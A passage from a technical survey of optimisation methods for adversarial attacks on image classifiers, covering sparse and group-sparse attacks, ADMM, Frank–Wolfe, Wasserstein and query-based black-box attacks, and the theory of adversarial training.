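Random search needs many more iterations. With fewer than about 1,000 iterations, Sparse-PGD far outperformed Sparse-RS on the networks not trained against sparse attacks. Long runs on 1,000 images took 42 to 45 minutes with Sparse-PGD, 59 with Sparse-RS and 750 with PGD₀.

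For structured perturbations, Sparse-PGD uses the scores to choose where to place whole shapes. It places a fixed pattern, such as a 3 × 3 square or a letter, at each chosen position and merges any overlaps. Finding the smallest number of overlapping shapes that covers a given perturbation is hard in general, so Sparse-PGD limits the number of shapes it places instead. This number is never below the minimum, so the perturbation always stays within the budget. When allowed to perturb one full row of a CIFAR-10 image, Sparse-PGD reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 93.9% to 1.0%, while Sparse-RS reduced it to 22.5%.

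Zhong and Liu also capped the size of each change inside a shape. On an undefended ImageNet-100 network with 83.0% clean accuracy, a circle of 208 pixels left 44.2% robust accuracy at a cap of 8/255 and 8.8% at 64/255. A letter A of 1,747 pixels left 2.0% at 8/255. With larger shapes, an attacker can succeed with much fainter changes.

### Later group-sparse attacks

StrAttack enforces group sparsity by splitting the problem into parts and solving them in turn. *GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2025) uses a two-phase algorithm instead. For targeted attacks, it reports a 100% success rate and average improvements in group sparsity of 50.9% on CIFAR-10 and 38.4% on ImageNet.

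Heshmati and colleagues avoid the jump at zero altogether. Their attack, ATOS (Attack Through Overlapping Sparsity), slides a window across the image and treats the pixels in each window position as a group. In place of the number of active groups, it penalises

$$\sum_G\Big(1-e^{-\|\delta_G\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)}\Big).$$

For a single entry with $\sigma=0.01$, a change of 0.05 adds almost 1 to the penalty, while a change of 0.001 adds 0.005. The sum therefore approaches the group count as $\sigma$ shrinks. ATOS starts with a large $\sigma$, for which the penalty is convex over the relevant range, and usually halves $\sigma$ at each stage. The penalty's gradient changes at a rate proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, so the attack multiplies the penalty by $\sigma^2$ to keep the same step size workable.

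Because the penalty is smooth, ATOS needs only gradient steps and clipping. The perturbation's entries become very small but rarely reach exactly zero. At the end, ATOS rounds every pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels of an image file, which removes the tiny changes. If the rounded image no longer fools the network, ATOS gives the loss more weight and starts again. Its perturbations are therefore preserved when the image is saved in an ordinary format, unlike those of ALMA prox.

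Heshmati and colleagues also ran GSE on three undefended networks. The table shows success rates, the average number of changed pixels, and the average number of 8 × 8 windows that contain a change. The windows overlap, with one starting at every pixel position where it fits. "Worst target" means the label to which the network originally assigned the lowest confidence.

| Network and attack | GSE success | GSE pixels | GSE windows | ATOS success | ATOS pixels | ATOS windows |
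|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 CNN, untargeted | 98.6% | 29 | 150 | 100% | 15 | 146 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN, worst target | 98.7% | 75 | 267 | 100% | 52 | 259 |
| ImageNet ResNet-152, untargeted | 98.4% | 558 | 1,392 | 100% | 666 | 998 |
| ImageNet ResNet-152, worst target | 99.6% | 2,953 | 5,830 | 100% | 1,957 | 2,261 |
| ImageNet ViT, untargeted | 100% | 374 | 1,107 | 100% | 860 | 860 |
| ImageNet ViT, worst target | 99.7% | 2,325 | 5,113 | 100% | 2,644 | 2,644 |

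ATOS touched fewer windows than GSE in all six cases, but GSE changed fewer pixels in three of them. However, the ATOS figures for the vision transformer (ViT) look wrong. In both rows, the average number of changed pixels exactly equals the average number of windows touched. Away from the image border, a single pixel lies in 64 windows, and any set of changed pixels touches more windows than it has pixels, so the exact match suggests a copying error.

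Heshmati and colleagues' rerun of the homotopy attack is harder to interpret. On the CIFAR-10 network, the group version succeeded in 63% of untargeted attacks and 51% of attacks on the worst target, whereas Zhu and colleagues reported 100%. The published algorithm keeps lowering $\lambda$ until it succeeds, so the failures probably reflect an iteration limit or a different setting. Each untargeted attack also took 199 seconds, compared with 0.13 for ATOS.

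Whether smoothing or a proximal step gave sparser attacks depended on the network. GSA-SCAD is a proximal attack that starts from a dense perturbation and gradually makes it sparse. In untargeted attacks where sparsity was counted in single entries, it changed 548 entries on ResNet-152, while ATOS, which uses smoothing, changed 141. On the ViT, GSA-SCAD changed 165 entries and ATOS changed 371.

### Using ℓ1 in place of ℓ0

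Replacing the count of nonzero entries with the ℓ1 norm makes the constraint set convex. The projection becomes unique and continuous, and the step-size-dependent traps disappear, although the loss remains non-convex. When every entry is capped at $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the replacement is justified because $|\delta_i|/\varepsilon$ is the largest convex function on $[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$ that never exceeds entry $i$'s contribution to the count.

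For a linear loss, replacing the penalty $\lambda\|\delta\|_0$ with $(\lambda/\varepsilon)\|\delta\|_1$ does not change the solution. Under the $\ell_0$ penalty, an entry moves to the cap when $\varepsilon|\partial f/\partial\delta_i|>\lambda$. Under the $\ell_1$ penalty, it moves to the cap when $|\partial f/\partial\delta_i|>\lambda/\varepsilon$, which is the same condition.

The ℓ0 and ℓ1 penalties give different results when the loss is curved. Suppose that fooling the network requires $\delta_1+\delta_2\ge0.1$ and that each entry may change by up to 0.1. The perturbations $(0.1,0)$ and $(0.05,0.05)$ have the same ℓ1 norm, so the ℓ1 penalty does not favour the sparser one. Soft-thresholding also shrinks the entries it keeps, while hard thresholding leaves them unchanged.

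A hard ℓ1 budget doesn't guarantee sparsity either. The usual budget of 12 on CIFAR-10, divided equally among an image's 3,072 entries, allows each to change by 0.0039, about one brightness step. Zhong and Liu cite Jiang and colleagues, who found that ℓ1-AutoAttack can fool networks with non-sparse perturbations where the sparser SLIDE attack fails.

Robustness to ℓ1 attacks only partly carries over to ℓ0 attacks. When Sparse-AutoAttack could change 20 pixels, the two ℓ1-trained networks that Zhong and Liu tested kept 16.9% and 16.8% accuracy. The networks trained for ℓ2 or ℓ∞ kept between 4.9% and 14.1%, and the best network trained directly on sparse perturbations kept 61.7%.

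## Alternatives when the projection or the gradient is hard to get

A proximal gradient step requires the gradient of the loss and an exact operator for the rest of the objective that is quick to compute. Such an operator may be unavailable because the objective has several non-smooth terms or because the admissible set has an awkward shape. The gradient is unavailable when the attacker can only send images to the network and read its outputs.

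### Giving each term its own copy

The proximal operator of a sum often has no formula even when every term has one. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which dates from the mid-1970s, gives each term its own copy of the perturbation and then pushes the copies to agree. With a single copy $q$, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta,q}\;f(\delta)+g(q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad q=\delta.$$

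Like ALMA prox, ADMM uses an augmented Lagrangian. Let $s$ be the multiplier divided by the penalty weight $\rho$. The augmented Lagrangian is

$$f(\delta)+g(q)+\frac\rho2\|q-\delta+s\|_2^2-\frac\rho2\|s\|_2^2,$$

and each iteration minimises it over $q$, then over $\delta$, and then adds the remaining disagreement to $s$:

$$\begin{aligned}q^+&=\operatorname{prox}_{g/\rho}(\delta-s),\\ \delta^+&=\arg\min_\delta\Big\{f(\delta)+\frac\rho2\|\delta-q^+-s\|_2^2\Big\},\\ s^+&=s+q^+-\delta^+.\end{aligned}$$

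When there are more non-smooth terms, ADMM gives each one its own copy of the variable and its own multiplier, so the proximal steps can be computed separately. StrAttack uses ADMM for this reason. It forms pixel groups by sliding a mask over the image, so the groups overlap, and the penalty on overlapping groups has no simple proximal operator.

In the one-entry example used to explain the multiplier in ALMA prox, $f(\delta)=-2\delta$, the budget is 0.03 and $\rho=100$. ADMM starts from zero and first gets $q=0$, $\delta=0.02$ and $s=-0.02$. In the second iteration, $q$ is the projection of 0.04, which is 0.03, and $\delta$ is also 0.03, so the two copies agree at the budget. The multiplier $\rho s=-2$ now equals the slope of $f$.

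### The 2018 ADMM attacks

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, used this split for minimum-norm attacks with a chosen wrong label. The copy $q$ carries the measure of size, and $\delta$ carries $c$ times the same score-margin loss as in EAD. Only the $q$-step changes from one measure to the next. With $v=\delta-s$, it is as follows:

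- For the squared ℓ2 norm, $q=\frac{\rho}{\rho+2}v$.
- For ℓ1, it soft-thresholds $v$ by $1/\rho$.
- For ℓ0, it sets an entry to zero if $v_i^2<2/\rho$ and keeps it otherwise.
- For ℓ∞, Zhao and colleagues found no closed form and ran 1,000 iterations of Adam.

Adam was unnecessary for the ℓ∞ proximal step because the Moreau decomposition gives the exact solution. It is $v$ minus the projection of $v$ onto the ℓ1 ball of radius $1/\rho$, which can be computed with one sort.

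The $\delta$-step has no closed-form solution for any distance measure because its objective contains the network. Zhao and colleagues minimize it with Adam, using Carlini and Wagner's change of variables to keep pixels in range. The last step updates $s$ as above.

For a convex problem, $\rho$ affects the speed of ADMM but not the solution. In the ℓ0 attack, however, $\rho$ also determines the smallest change that the attack keeps. It keeps an entry of $v$ only if the magnitude exceeds 0.82 at the initial $\rho$ of 3 on MNIST, or 0.22 at the initial $\rho$ of 40 on CIFAR-10. A smaller $\rho$ therefore tends to produce fewer and larger changes, but makes the attack fail more often. The ℓ0 attack searches over $\rho$ and fixes $c$, whereas the ℓ2 attack fixes $\rho$ and searches over $c$.

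The table gives the average size of successful perturbations with a random target label. Each cell lists the result for the ADMM attack first, then the result for the strongest other attack tested. All of these attacks succeeded every time.

| Measure | Rival | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | C&W | 15.7 / 17.5 | 18.8 / 19.6 | – |
| ℓ1 | EAD | 10.6 / 12.5 | 5.0 / 6.4 | 92.7 / 165.5 |
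| ℓ2 | C&W | 1.87 / 2.00 | 0.337 / 0.347 | 0.568 / 0.681 |
| ℓ∞ | Iterative FGSM | 0.178 / 0.233 | 0.0114 / 0.015 | 0.0059 / 0.0128 |

The ℓ2 gains are small on the two easier datasets. The ℓ∞ gains are larger, but they are over a ten-step attack, which is a weak baseline. The ADMM attacks also compute many network gradients, up to 10 × 9 × 1,000 = 90,000 per attack for the ℓ2 version and 80 × 2,000 = 160,000 for the ℓ1 version, so part of their advantage may come from long runs.

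### When ADMM converges

ADMM converges for convex problems under mild conditions, but a network's loss is not convex. *Global Convergence of ADMM in Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization* (2015) proves convergence for a class of non-convex problems, including some with sparsity penalties such as SCAD. A short calculation for two copies shows why smoothness matters.

Suppose that the gradient of $f$ changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, and that every step is exact. Setting the derivative in the $\delta$-step to zero gives $\nabla f(\delta^+)=\rho s^+$, so the multiplier always equals the current gradient. After the first iteration, the three steps change the augmented Lagrangian as follows. The $q$-step cannot raise it. If $\rho>\beta$, the $\delta$-step lowers it by at least $\frac{\rho-\beta}2\|\delta^+-\delta\|_2^2$. The multiplier update raises it by

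$$\rho\|s^+-s\|_2^2=\frac1\rho\|\nabla f(\delta^+)-\nabla f(\delta)\|_2^2\le\frac{\beta^2}\rho\|\delta^+-\delta\|_2^2.$$

The decrease outweighs the increase when $\rho>2\beta$. This does not require the $q$-step to be convex, so ADMM can handle a non-convex $g$ if the proximal operator of $g$ is computed exactly. If $\rho$ is too small, however, a step may not be well defined. For example, when $f(\delta)=-\frac\beta2\delta^2$ and $\rho<\beta$, the $\delta$-step has no minimum.

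A ReLU network may have no finite $\beta$, as in the earlier analysis of projected gradient steps. Where $\beta$ exists, it is proportional to $c$, so a fixed $\rho$ can satisfy the condition for one value of $c$ in the ℓ2 attack's search and violate it for the next. A finite run of Adam also doesn't solve the $\delta$-step exactly. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the 2018 attacks, although their empirical results are good.

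### Frank–Wolfe replaces the projection with a linear problem

The Frank–Wolfe method, from 1956, never leaves the admissible set, so it has nothing to project. With $w=-\nabla f(\delta)$ as before, it finds the admissible perturbation that maximises the linearised loss and moves part of the way there:

$$v\in\arg\max_{p\in C}\langle w,p\rangle,\qquad\delta^+=(1-\gamma)\delta+\gamma v,\qquad0\le\gamma\le1.$$

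Since $C$ is convex, the average of two admissible perturbations is admissible. Ignoring the pixel range, the maximisers over balls of radius $\varepsilon$ are:

| Norm | Maximiser $v$ | Largest value of $\langle w,v\rangle$ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | $\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(w)$ | $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ |
| ℓ2 | $\varepsilon w/\lVert w\rVert_2$ | $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$ |
| ℓ1 | $\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(w_i)$ in one entry $i$ with the largest $\lvert w_i\rvert$, zero elsewhere | $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_\infty$ |

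The last column is $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm. Adding the pixel range is no harder than it was for projection. For ℓ∞ one clips $v$, and for ℓ1 one uses Croce and Hein's greedy rule. For ℓ2, the maximiser has entries $\operatorname{sign}(w_i)\min\{a|w_i|,m_i\}$, where $m_i$ is how far entry $i$ can move in the direction of $\operatorname{sign}(w_i)$ before it reaches the pixel limit. The scale $a$ is large enough to use the whole budget or, if the budget allows, to push every entry with a non-zero gradient to its limit.

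The method also measures its own progress. The Frank–Wolfe gap $\langle w,v-\delta\rangle$ is exactly the stationarity measure $c(\delta)$ from the first section, and costs one inner product once $v$ is known. If $D$ is the largest distance between two admissible perturbations, the upper bound on a smooth $f$ gives

$$f(\delta^+)\le f(\delta)-\gamma\,c(\delta)+\frac{\beta\gamma^2D^2}2.$$

Adding this up over $K$ iterations and choosing the best constant $\gamma$ yields

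$$\min_{0\le k<K}c(\delta^k)\le D\sqrt{\frac{2\beta\,(f(\delta^0)-f^\star)}K},$$

provided that this $\gamma$ is at most 1. The smallest gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt K$, the same order as the gradient mapping in projected gradient descent.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the gradient with a running average of gradients and proved the same convergence rate. Their bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{(3-\mu)/(1-\mu)}$, where $\mu$ is the weight on past gradients. At $\mu=0.9$ this is about 4.6, so the theorem doesn't support using momentum, which they justify by experiment. They also acknowledge that the smoothness assumption doesn't hold for networks in general.

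On ImageNet, with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and a chosen wrong label for each of 250 images, Chen and colleagues' Frank–Wolfe attack succeeded on every image, taking 4.8 iterations on average. PGD and momentum FGSM also succeeded on every image, averaging 8.7 and 5.0 iterations respectively. The Frank–Wolfe perturbations had an average ℓ∞ size of 0.019, compared with 0.049 for the other two attacks. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller size to the factor $1-\gamma$, which pulls each iterate towards the clean image.

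Despite that pull, the iterates approach the corner $\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(w)$ if the gradient signs never change. The perturbation is small after five iterations because each iteration covers only part of the distance to the corner. A sign attack with steps of 0.004 would also have reached only 0.02 by then. Someone who wants the smallest perturbation would do better with an attack designed to find it.

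### Frank–Wolfe under an ℓ1 budget

In ℓ1 the linear step changes one entry, so $K$ iterations from the clean image change at most $K$ entries. The attack is sparse but slow to spread its budget over many entries. *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) tests whether more advanced versions help. One of them, away-steps Frank–Wolfe, keeps a list of the corners it has mixed and can remove weight directly from a bad one, whereas the plain method reduces that weight only by averaging in other corners at later steps.

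Away steps and momentum made almost no difference. The accuracy of a ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 fell from 94.37% on clean images to 92.08% after ten plain iterations, 92.10% with away steps and 92.13% with momentum. The plain attack changed 2.78 entries on average. But the budget was only 64/255, or about 0.25, and Croce and Hein use one about 48 times as large, so no ℓ1 attack could change an image much.

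The comparison with PGD is less informative than it looks. PGD left accuracy at 94.19%, hardly below the clean accuracy, after changing an average of 2,957 of the 3,072 entries. Spreading an ℓ1 budget of 0.25 over that many entries is inefficient, and Korotkova and Katrutsa didn't test ℓ1-APGD, whose steps are sparse by design. Their results for a vision transformer include a row for ten Frank–Wolfe iterations with the same four accuracies as the ResNet-56. The transformer's accuracy was still at least 97.21% after five iterations, so the row is probably a copying error and its apparent advantage should be disregarded.

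### Low-rank perturbations

Frank–Wolfe has a clearer advantage when projection requires a matrix decomposition. Treat one colour channel of the perturbation as a matrix. Its nuclear norm is the sum of its singular values, and a limit on that sum favours matrices of low rank in the same way that an ℓ1 limit favours sparse vectors. Projection onto the nuclear-norm ball needs a singular value decomposition, followed by the ℓ1-ball projection of the singular values. The linear step needs only the pair of singular vectors that belongs to the largest singular value of the gradient:

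$$v=\varepsilon\,u_1v_1^\top.$$

Iterative methods find this pair without computing the others. Each iteration adds a matrix of rank one.

In *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*, Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020) used this step to build an attack. They were partly motivated by a defence that deletes random pixels and fills them in by assuming the image has low rank. This defence might remove scattered noise but let a low-rank perturbation through. The attack's perturbations tend to look like blur, and a version with a separate nuclear norm for each region can confine the blur to one object.

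A revised version of *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2021) reports that the attack reduced an adversarially trained ImageNet network to near-zero accuracy with half the ℓ2 distortion of PGD. This shows that robustness in one norm may not carry over to another constraint set. The result doesn't show which optimiser is better, because the two attacks worked under different constraints.

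Both versions enforce the pixel range only at the end, by clipping, because a linear step over the intersection of the two sets is hard. Clipping can increase the nuclear norm of the perturbation, though it can't increase the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. For example, a 2 × 2 perturbation in which every entry is 0.5 has nuclear norm 1. If one pixel is already white, clipping sets its entry to zero and raises the nuclear norm to $\sqrt5/2\approx1.118$, so the final image may exceed the budget by about 12%.

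### Moving pixel mass

Shifting a bright dot by one pixel changes two entries by a large amount, though a viewer would hardly notice. The Wasserstein distance assigns it a small size. Scale the image so that its pixel values sum to 1, and think of them as mass. A transport plan $\Pi$ records how much mass $\Pi_{ij}$ goes from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. The Wasserstein distance to another image $x'$ is the cost of the cheapest plan:

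$$W(x,x')=\min_{\Pi\ge0}\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}d_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad\sum_i\Pi_{ij}=x'_j.$$

Moving 1% of an image's mass by one pixel has a transport cost of 0.01. To project onto a ball defined by this cost, the attacker must find the nearest image in the ball and a transport plan showing that it is within the radius. For a greyscale image with 1,024 pixels, the plan has about a million entries $\Pi_{ij}$, each giving the mass moved from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$. Restricting movement to a 5 × 5 window leaves at most 25,600 entries, but each projection still requires solving an optimisation problem.

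Wong, Schmidt and Kolter introduced this attack in 2019, in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*. They add an entropy term to the projection, which favours plans that spread mass over many destinations. The dual problem then has simple updates that rescale the plan, similar to those in the Sinkhorn algorithm for optimal transport. The attack reduced ordinary CIFAR-10 networks to 3% accuracy at a radius of 0.1. But the entropy term changes the solution, so the projection is only approximate and can move an image that was already inside the ball.

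Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, work with the plan itself. The attacked image is the vector of its column sums, so the loss has a gradient with respect to $\Pi$. After a gradient step has produced a matrix $G$, the projection solves

$$\min_{\Pi\ge0}\;\frac12\sum_{i,j}(\Pi_{ij}-G_{ij})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}d_{ij}\le\varepsilon.$$

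Only the limit on transport cost connects the rows. With a multiplier $\mu\ge0$ on that limit, row $i$ of the solution is the projection of the vector with entries $G_{ij}-\mu d_{ij}$ onto the non-negative vectors with sum $x_i$. The same problem arises in projecting onto the ℓ1 ball, and it can be solved by sorting and thresholding. The transport cost never rises as $\mu$ grows, so bisection finds the right $\mu$.

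The linear step for Frank–Wolfe is simpler. For a given $\mu$, each pixel's mass moves to the destination $j$ with the largest $w_j-\mu d_{ij}$. Suppose the gain $w_j$ is 0 if the mass stays where it is, 3 if it moves one pixel, and 5 if it moves two. Then the mass moves two pixels at $\mu=1$, moves one pixel at $\mu=2.5$, and stays where it is at $\mu=4$.

At a radius of 0.005, Wu and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a residual network on CIFAR-10 to 3.4%. The earlier attack, which used the approximate projection, only reduced it to 65.6%. The error in the projection had made the network look far more robust than it was. This effect was much larger than the one Croce and Hein found for ℓ1.

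### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker without the network's weights can still compute the constraint step, because it depends only on the clean image and the budget. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses this in an attack called ZO-ADMM. ZO stands for zeroth-order, which means that the method uses only function values. The penalty $\lambda\|q\|_2^2$, the ℓ∞ cap and the pixel range all apply to the copy $q$. The exact update for $q$ multiplies $\delta-s$ by $\rho/(\rho+2\lambda)$ and clips the result, which requires no queries to the network.

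For the $\delta$-step, the attack draws $Q$ random directions $u_j$ of length 1 and compares the loss a small distance $\nu$ along each with the loss at the current point:

$$\hat\nabla f(\delta)=\frac n{\nu Q}\sum_{j=1}^Q\big[f(\delta+\nu u_j)-f(\delta)\big]u_j.$$

A random direction captures on average $1/n$ of the gradient's squared length, which is why the estimate includes the factor $n$. The estimate is very noisy. With $Q=20$ on CIFAR-10 and small $\nu$, its cosine similarity with the true gradient is typically around $\sqrt{20/3072}\approx0.08$. Yet each estimate needs only 21 queries, and the errors partly cancel over many iterations.

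Solving the $\delta$-step fully would need many estimates. ZO-ADMM replaces $f$ with its linear approximation plus a penalty $\frac\eta2$ times the squared distance from the current $\delta$. One estimate then gives the whole update:

$$\delta^+=\frac{\eta\,\delta+\rho\,(q^++s)-\hat\nabla f(\delta)}{\eta+\rho}.$$

The table shows results on ImageNet with an Inception-v3 network. Query counts are averages up to the first success. ZOO estimates one partial derivative at a time. The other attacks use random directions, and Bandits also reuses information from earlier gradients.

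| Attack | Untargeted success | Queries | Targeted success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 90% | 15,631 | 78% | 2,110,000 |
| Query-limited attack | 100% | 4,785 | 98% | 34,128 |
| Bandits | 94% | 1,259 | – | – |
| ZO-ADMM | 98% | 891 | 97% | 16,058 |

These counts exclude the queries that ZO-ADMM later uses to shrink the perturbation. Zhao and colleagues also tried Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past queries and uses it to choose the next one. On CIFAR-10 it needed 46 queries, compared with 421 for ZO-ADMM, but its perturbations had an average ℓ2 norm of 5.29 instead of 0.417, and it succeeded 84% of the time instead of 99%.

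If the network returns only a label, the loss jumps between two values, and small changes to the input usually leave it unchanged. ZO-ADMM therefore starts from an image of the target class and averages the label-based loss over ten random shifts of the input, which gives a smoother function to estimate. With this method, targeted attacks on ImageNet took 1.52 million queries to reach the distortion of ZOO's first successful attack.

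Frank–Wolfe can also use estimated gradients. In a 2018 test by Chen and colleagues at the same ImageNet cap of 0.05, it succeeded in 98.4% of targeted attacks with an average of 15,099 queries, while PGD with estimated gradients succeeded in 88% with an average of 26,303. Their convergence theorem requires the number of random directions per iteration to be $n$ times the number of iterations, but the experiments used as few as 25 directions, so the theorem doesn't explain the result.

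Later score-based attacks, such as Square Attack and Sparse-RS, often replaced gradient estimation with random search. Square Attack makes changes to random squares of the image and keeps those that raise the loss. For networks that return only labels, HopSkipJump (2019) estimates the direction of the decision boundary at points on the boundary, where small random shifts change the label.

### Distances without a usable projection

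For some measures of perturbation size, both the projection and the linear step are hard to compute. A perceptual distance, for example, compares the activations that two images produce inside a neural network, because these match human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. The images within a given perceptual distance of the original form a complicated, non-convex set, and projecting onto this set requires optimising through the network.

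PWCF, the general constrained solver by Liang and colleagues, needs only a distance that is differentiable almost everywhere. It can maximise the loss under a budget or find the closest input that gets a wrong label. At each iteration, its underlying solver, PyGRANSO, approximates the objective by a quadratic function and the constraints by linear ones. It solves this simpler problem to get a search direction, then chooses the step length by line search.

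Requiring each pixel to lie in $[0,1]$ would add thousands of constraints and slow every iteration, so PWCF combines them into one. If $h_i$ is the amount by which pixel $i$ lies outside this range, the single constraint $\|h\|\le0$ holds exactly when all the pixels are in range. This constraint function has a kink where pixels reach the limits of the range, but PyGRANSO accepts such functions.

A stopping test based on the size of the gradient would fail at such points. The gradient of $|\delta-0.02|$ has size 1 everywhere except at the minimum, where it doesn't exist. PyGRANSO's test is based on gradient sampling, which checks whether some weighted average of nearby gradients is close to zero. The gradients on either side of the minimum are $-1$ and $1$, which average to zero, so the solver can detect the minimum.

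In their study of stopping times, Liang and colleagues set the tolerances for this measure and for the total constraint violation to 0.01, and limited fixed-budget attacks to 400 iterations and minimum-norm attacks to 4,000. A run that reaches the limit may still be useful, since the user can inspect the remaining violation and decide whether to continue. The tolerance also needs care, because a violation of 0.01 is a third of an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 unless one rescales the constraints.

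For the ordinary norms, PWCF added little to APGD in the earlier tests and was much slower. It is more useful for distances that APGD can't handle. Liang and colleagues found that different combinations of solver, loss and distance produce perturbations with different sparsity, so a slow solver can still find some examples that a faster one misses.

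## Adversarial training against a constrained adversary

Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbations computed to maximise its current loss, is a min–max problem. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_\delta\big\{L(\theta;x+\delta,y)-\iota_C(\delta)\big\}\Big].$$

The indicator function is subtracted because the attacker maximises the objective, which is therefore $-\infty$ for every inadmissible perturbation. The set $C$ differs between images because the perturbations that keep pixels within the valid range depend on $x$.

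### One training step

A training step with an ℓ∞ budget goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images and a random admissible perturbation for each.
2. Keep $\theta$ fixed and run PGD for $K$ iterations, each a sign step followed by clipping.
3. Keep the perturbations fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ at the attacked images, and take one gradient step on $\theta$.

Adversarial training with $K$ attack steps needs $K+1$ gradient computations where ordinary training needs one. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports that, on CIFAR-10 with $K=10$, training a large network, WideResNet-34-10, took 24.2 hours adversarially and 2.7 hours ordinarily.

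On the smaller ResNet-18, ordinary training gave 94.64% accuracy on clean images and 0% under AutoAttack at $\varepsilon=8/255$. Adversarial training gave 81.53% and 48.33%.

### Danskin's theorem

The weight update treats $\delta$ as a constant, although the worst perturbation moves when the weights change. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, explains when this is legitimate. For one image, let

$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in C}L(\theta;x+\delta,y),$$

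and let $S(\theta)$ be the set of perturbations that attain the maximum. If $C$ is closed and bounded, and $L$ and its gradient in $\theta$ are continuous, then the slope of $\phi$ in any direction $h$ is

$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S(\theta)}\langle\nabla_\theta L(\theta;x+\delta,y),h\rangle.$$

If there is only one maximiser $\delta^\star$, $\phi$ is differentiable and $\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta;x+\delta^\star,y)$, which is the gradient that adversarial training uses. The change in $\delta^\star$ as $\theta$ changes has no first-order effect on $\phi$. In an ℓ∞ ball, for instance, the loss has zero slope in every entry of $\delta^\star$ strictly between its limits, and an entry at a limit where the slope is nonzero stays there under small changes in $\theta$.

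The update can fail when there are several maximisers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry and colleagues, 2017), which made PGD training standard, includes a corollary that the negative gradient at any maximiser, if nonzero, lowers $\phi$. But *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the robust loss rises whatever the learning rate.

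A two-weight example shows how this can happen. Let $L=1+\theta_1+2\theta_2\delta$ with $|\delta|\le1$, so the worst-case loss is $\phi(\theta)=1+\theta_1+2|\theta_2|$. At $\theta=(0,0)$ every $\delta$ is a maximiser. Suppose the attack returns $\delta=1$, where the gradient is $(1,2)$. A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ then moves to $\theta=(-\eta,-2\eta)$, where the attacker switches to $\delta=-1$ and the worst-case loss rises from $1$ to $1+3\eta$.

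The corollary's proof shows that $\phi$ rises along the gradient and concludes that it falls in the opposite direction. This follows only if $\phi$ is differentiable. In the example, $\phi$ has slope 5 along $(1,2)$ and slope 3 along $(-1,-2)$, so it rises in both directions.

When $L$ is convex in $\theta$, the subgradients of $\phi$ are exactly the weighted averages of the gradients at the maximisers, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states. Here the average of $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$ is $(1,0)$, and a step against it does lower $\phi$, to $1-\eta$. Danskin's Descent Direction, a method from Latorre and colleagues, uses this property. It approximates the steepest descent direction from a finite set of adversarial examples, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains.

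On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that this raised robustness faster early in training and was more stable than PGD training. But PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU activations with batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of intermediate values), and the researchers had no explanation for this. Exact ties may matter less in practice than the quality of the attack.

### When the attack misses the maximum

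In practice PGD often stops at a perturbation that does not maximise the loss. Suppose a one-pixel loss has peaks of $1+\theta$ at $\delta=-\varepsilon$ and $0.8-\theta$ at $\delta=\varepsilon$, and is lower in between. At $\theta=0$ the worst perturbation is $-\varepsilon$, but the attack gets stuck at $\varepsilon$. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ there is $-1$, so the update increases $\theta$ by $\eta$.

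The loss at the perturbation the attack found drops to $0.8-\eta$, while the worst-case loss rises to $1+\eta$. Someone monitoring only the training loss would see steady progress.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* offers a weaker justification for such updates. If the perturbation found is the worst in some smaller set, the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that set. In the example, this covers an attacker who stays near $\varepsilon$, but not one who can reach $-\varepsilon$. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also concedes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to PGD training, and relies on the method's good results in practice, at least against the norm used in training.

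### What the convergence theory covers

Simple gradient steps can diverge even when a min–max problem is differentiable. For example, when $\theta$ minimises and $\delta$ maximises $f(\theta,\delta)=\theta\delta$ without constraints, each pair of simultaneous gradient steps of size $\eta$ multiplies the squared distance from the solution $(0,0)$ by $1+\eta^2$, so the iterates spiral outwards.

For minimisation alone, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition is a popular substitute for convexity. It requires

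$$f(z)-\inf f\le c\,\|\nabla f(z)\|_2^2$$

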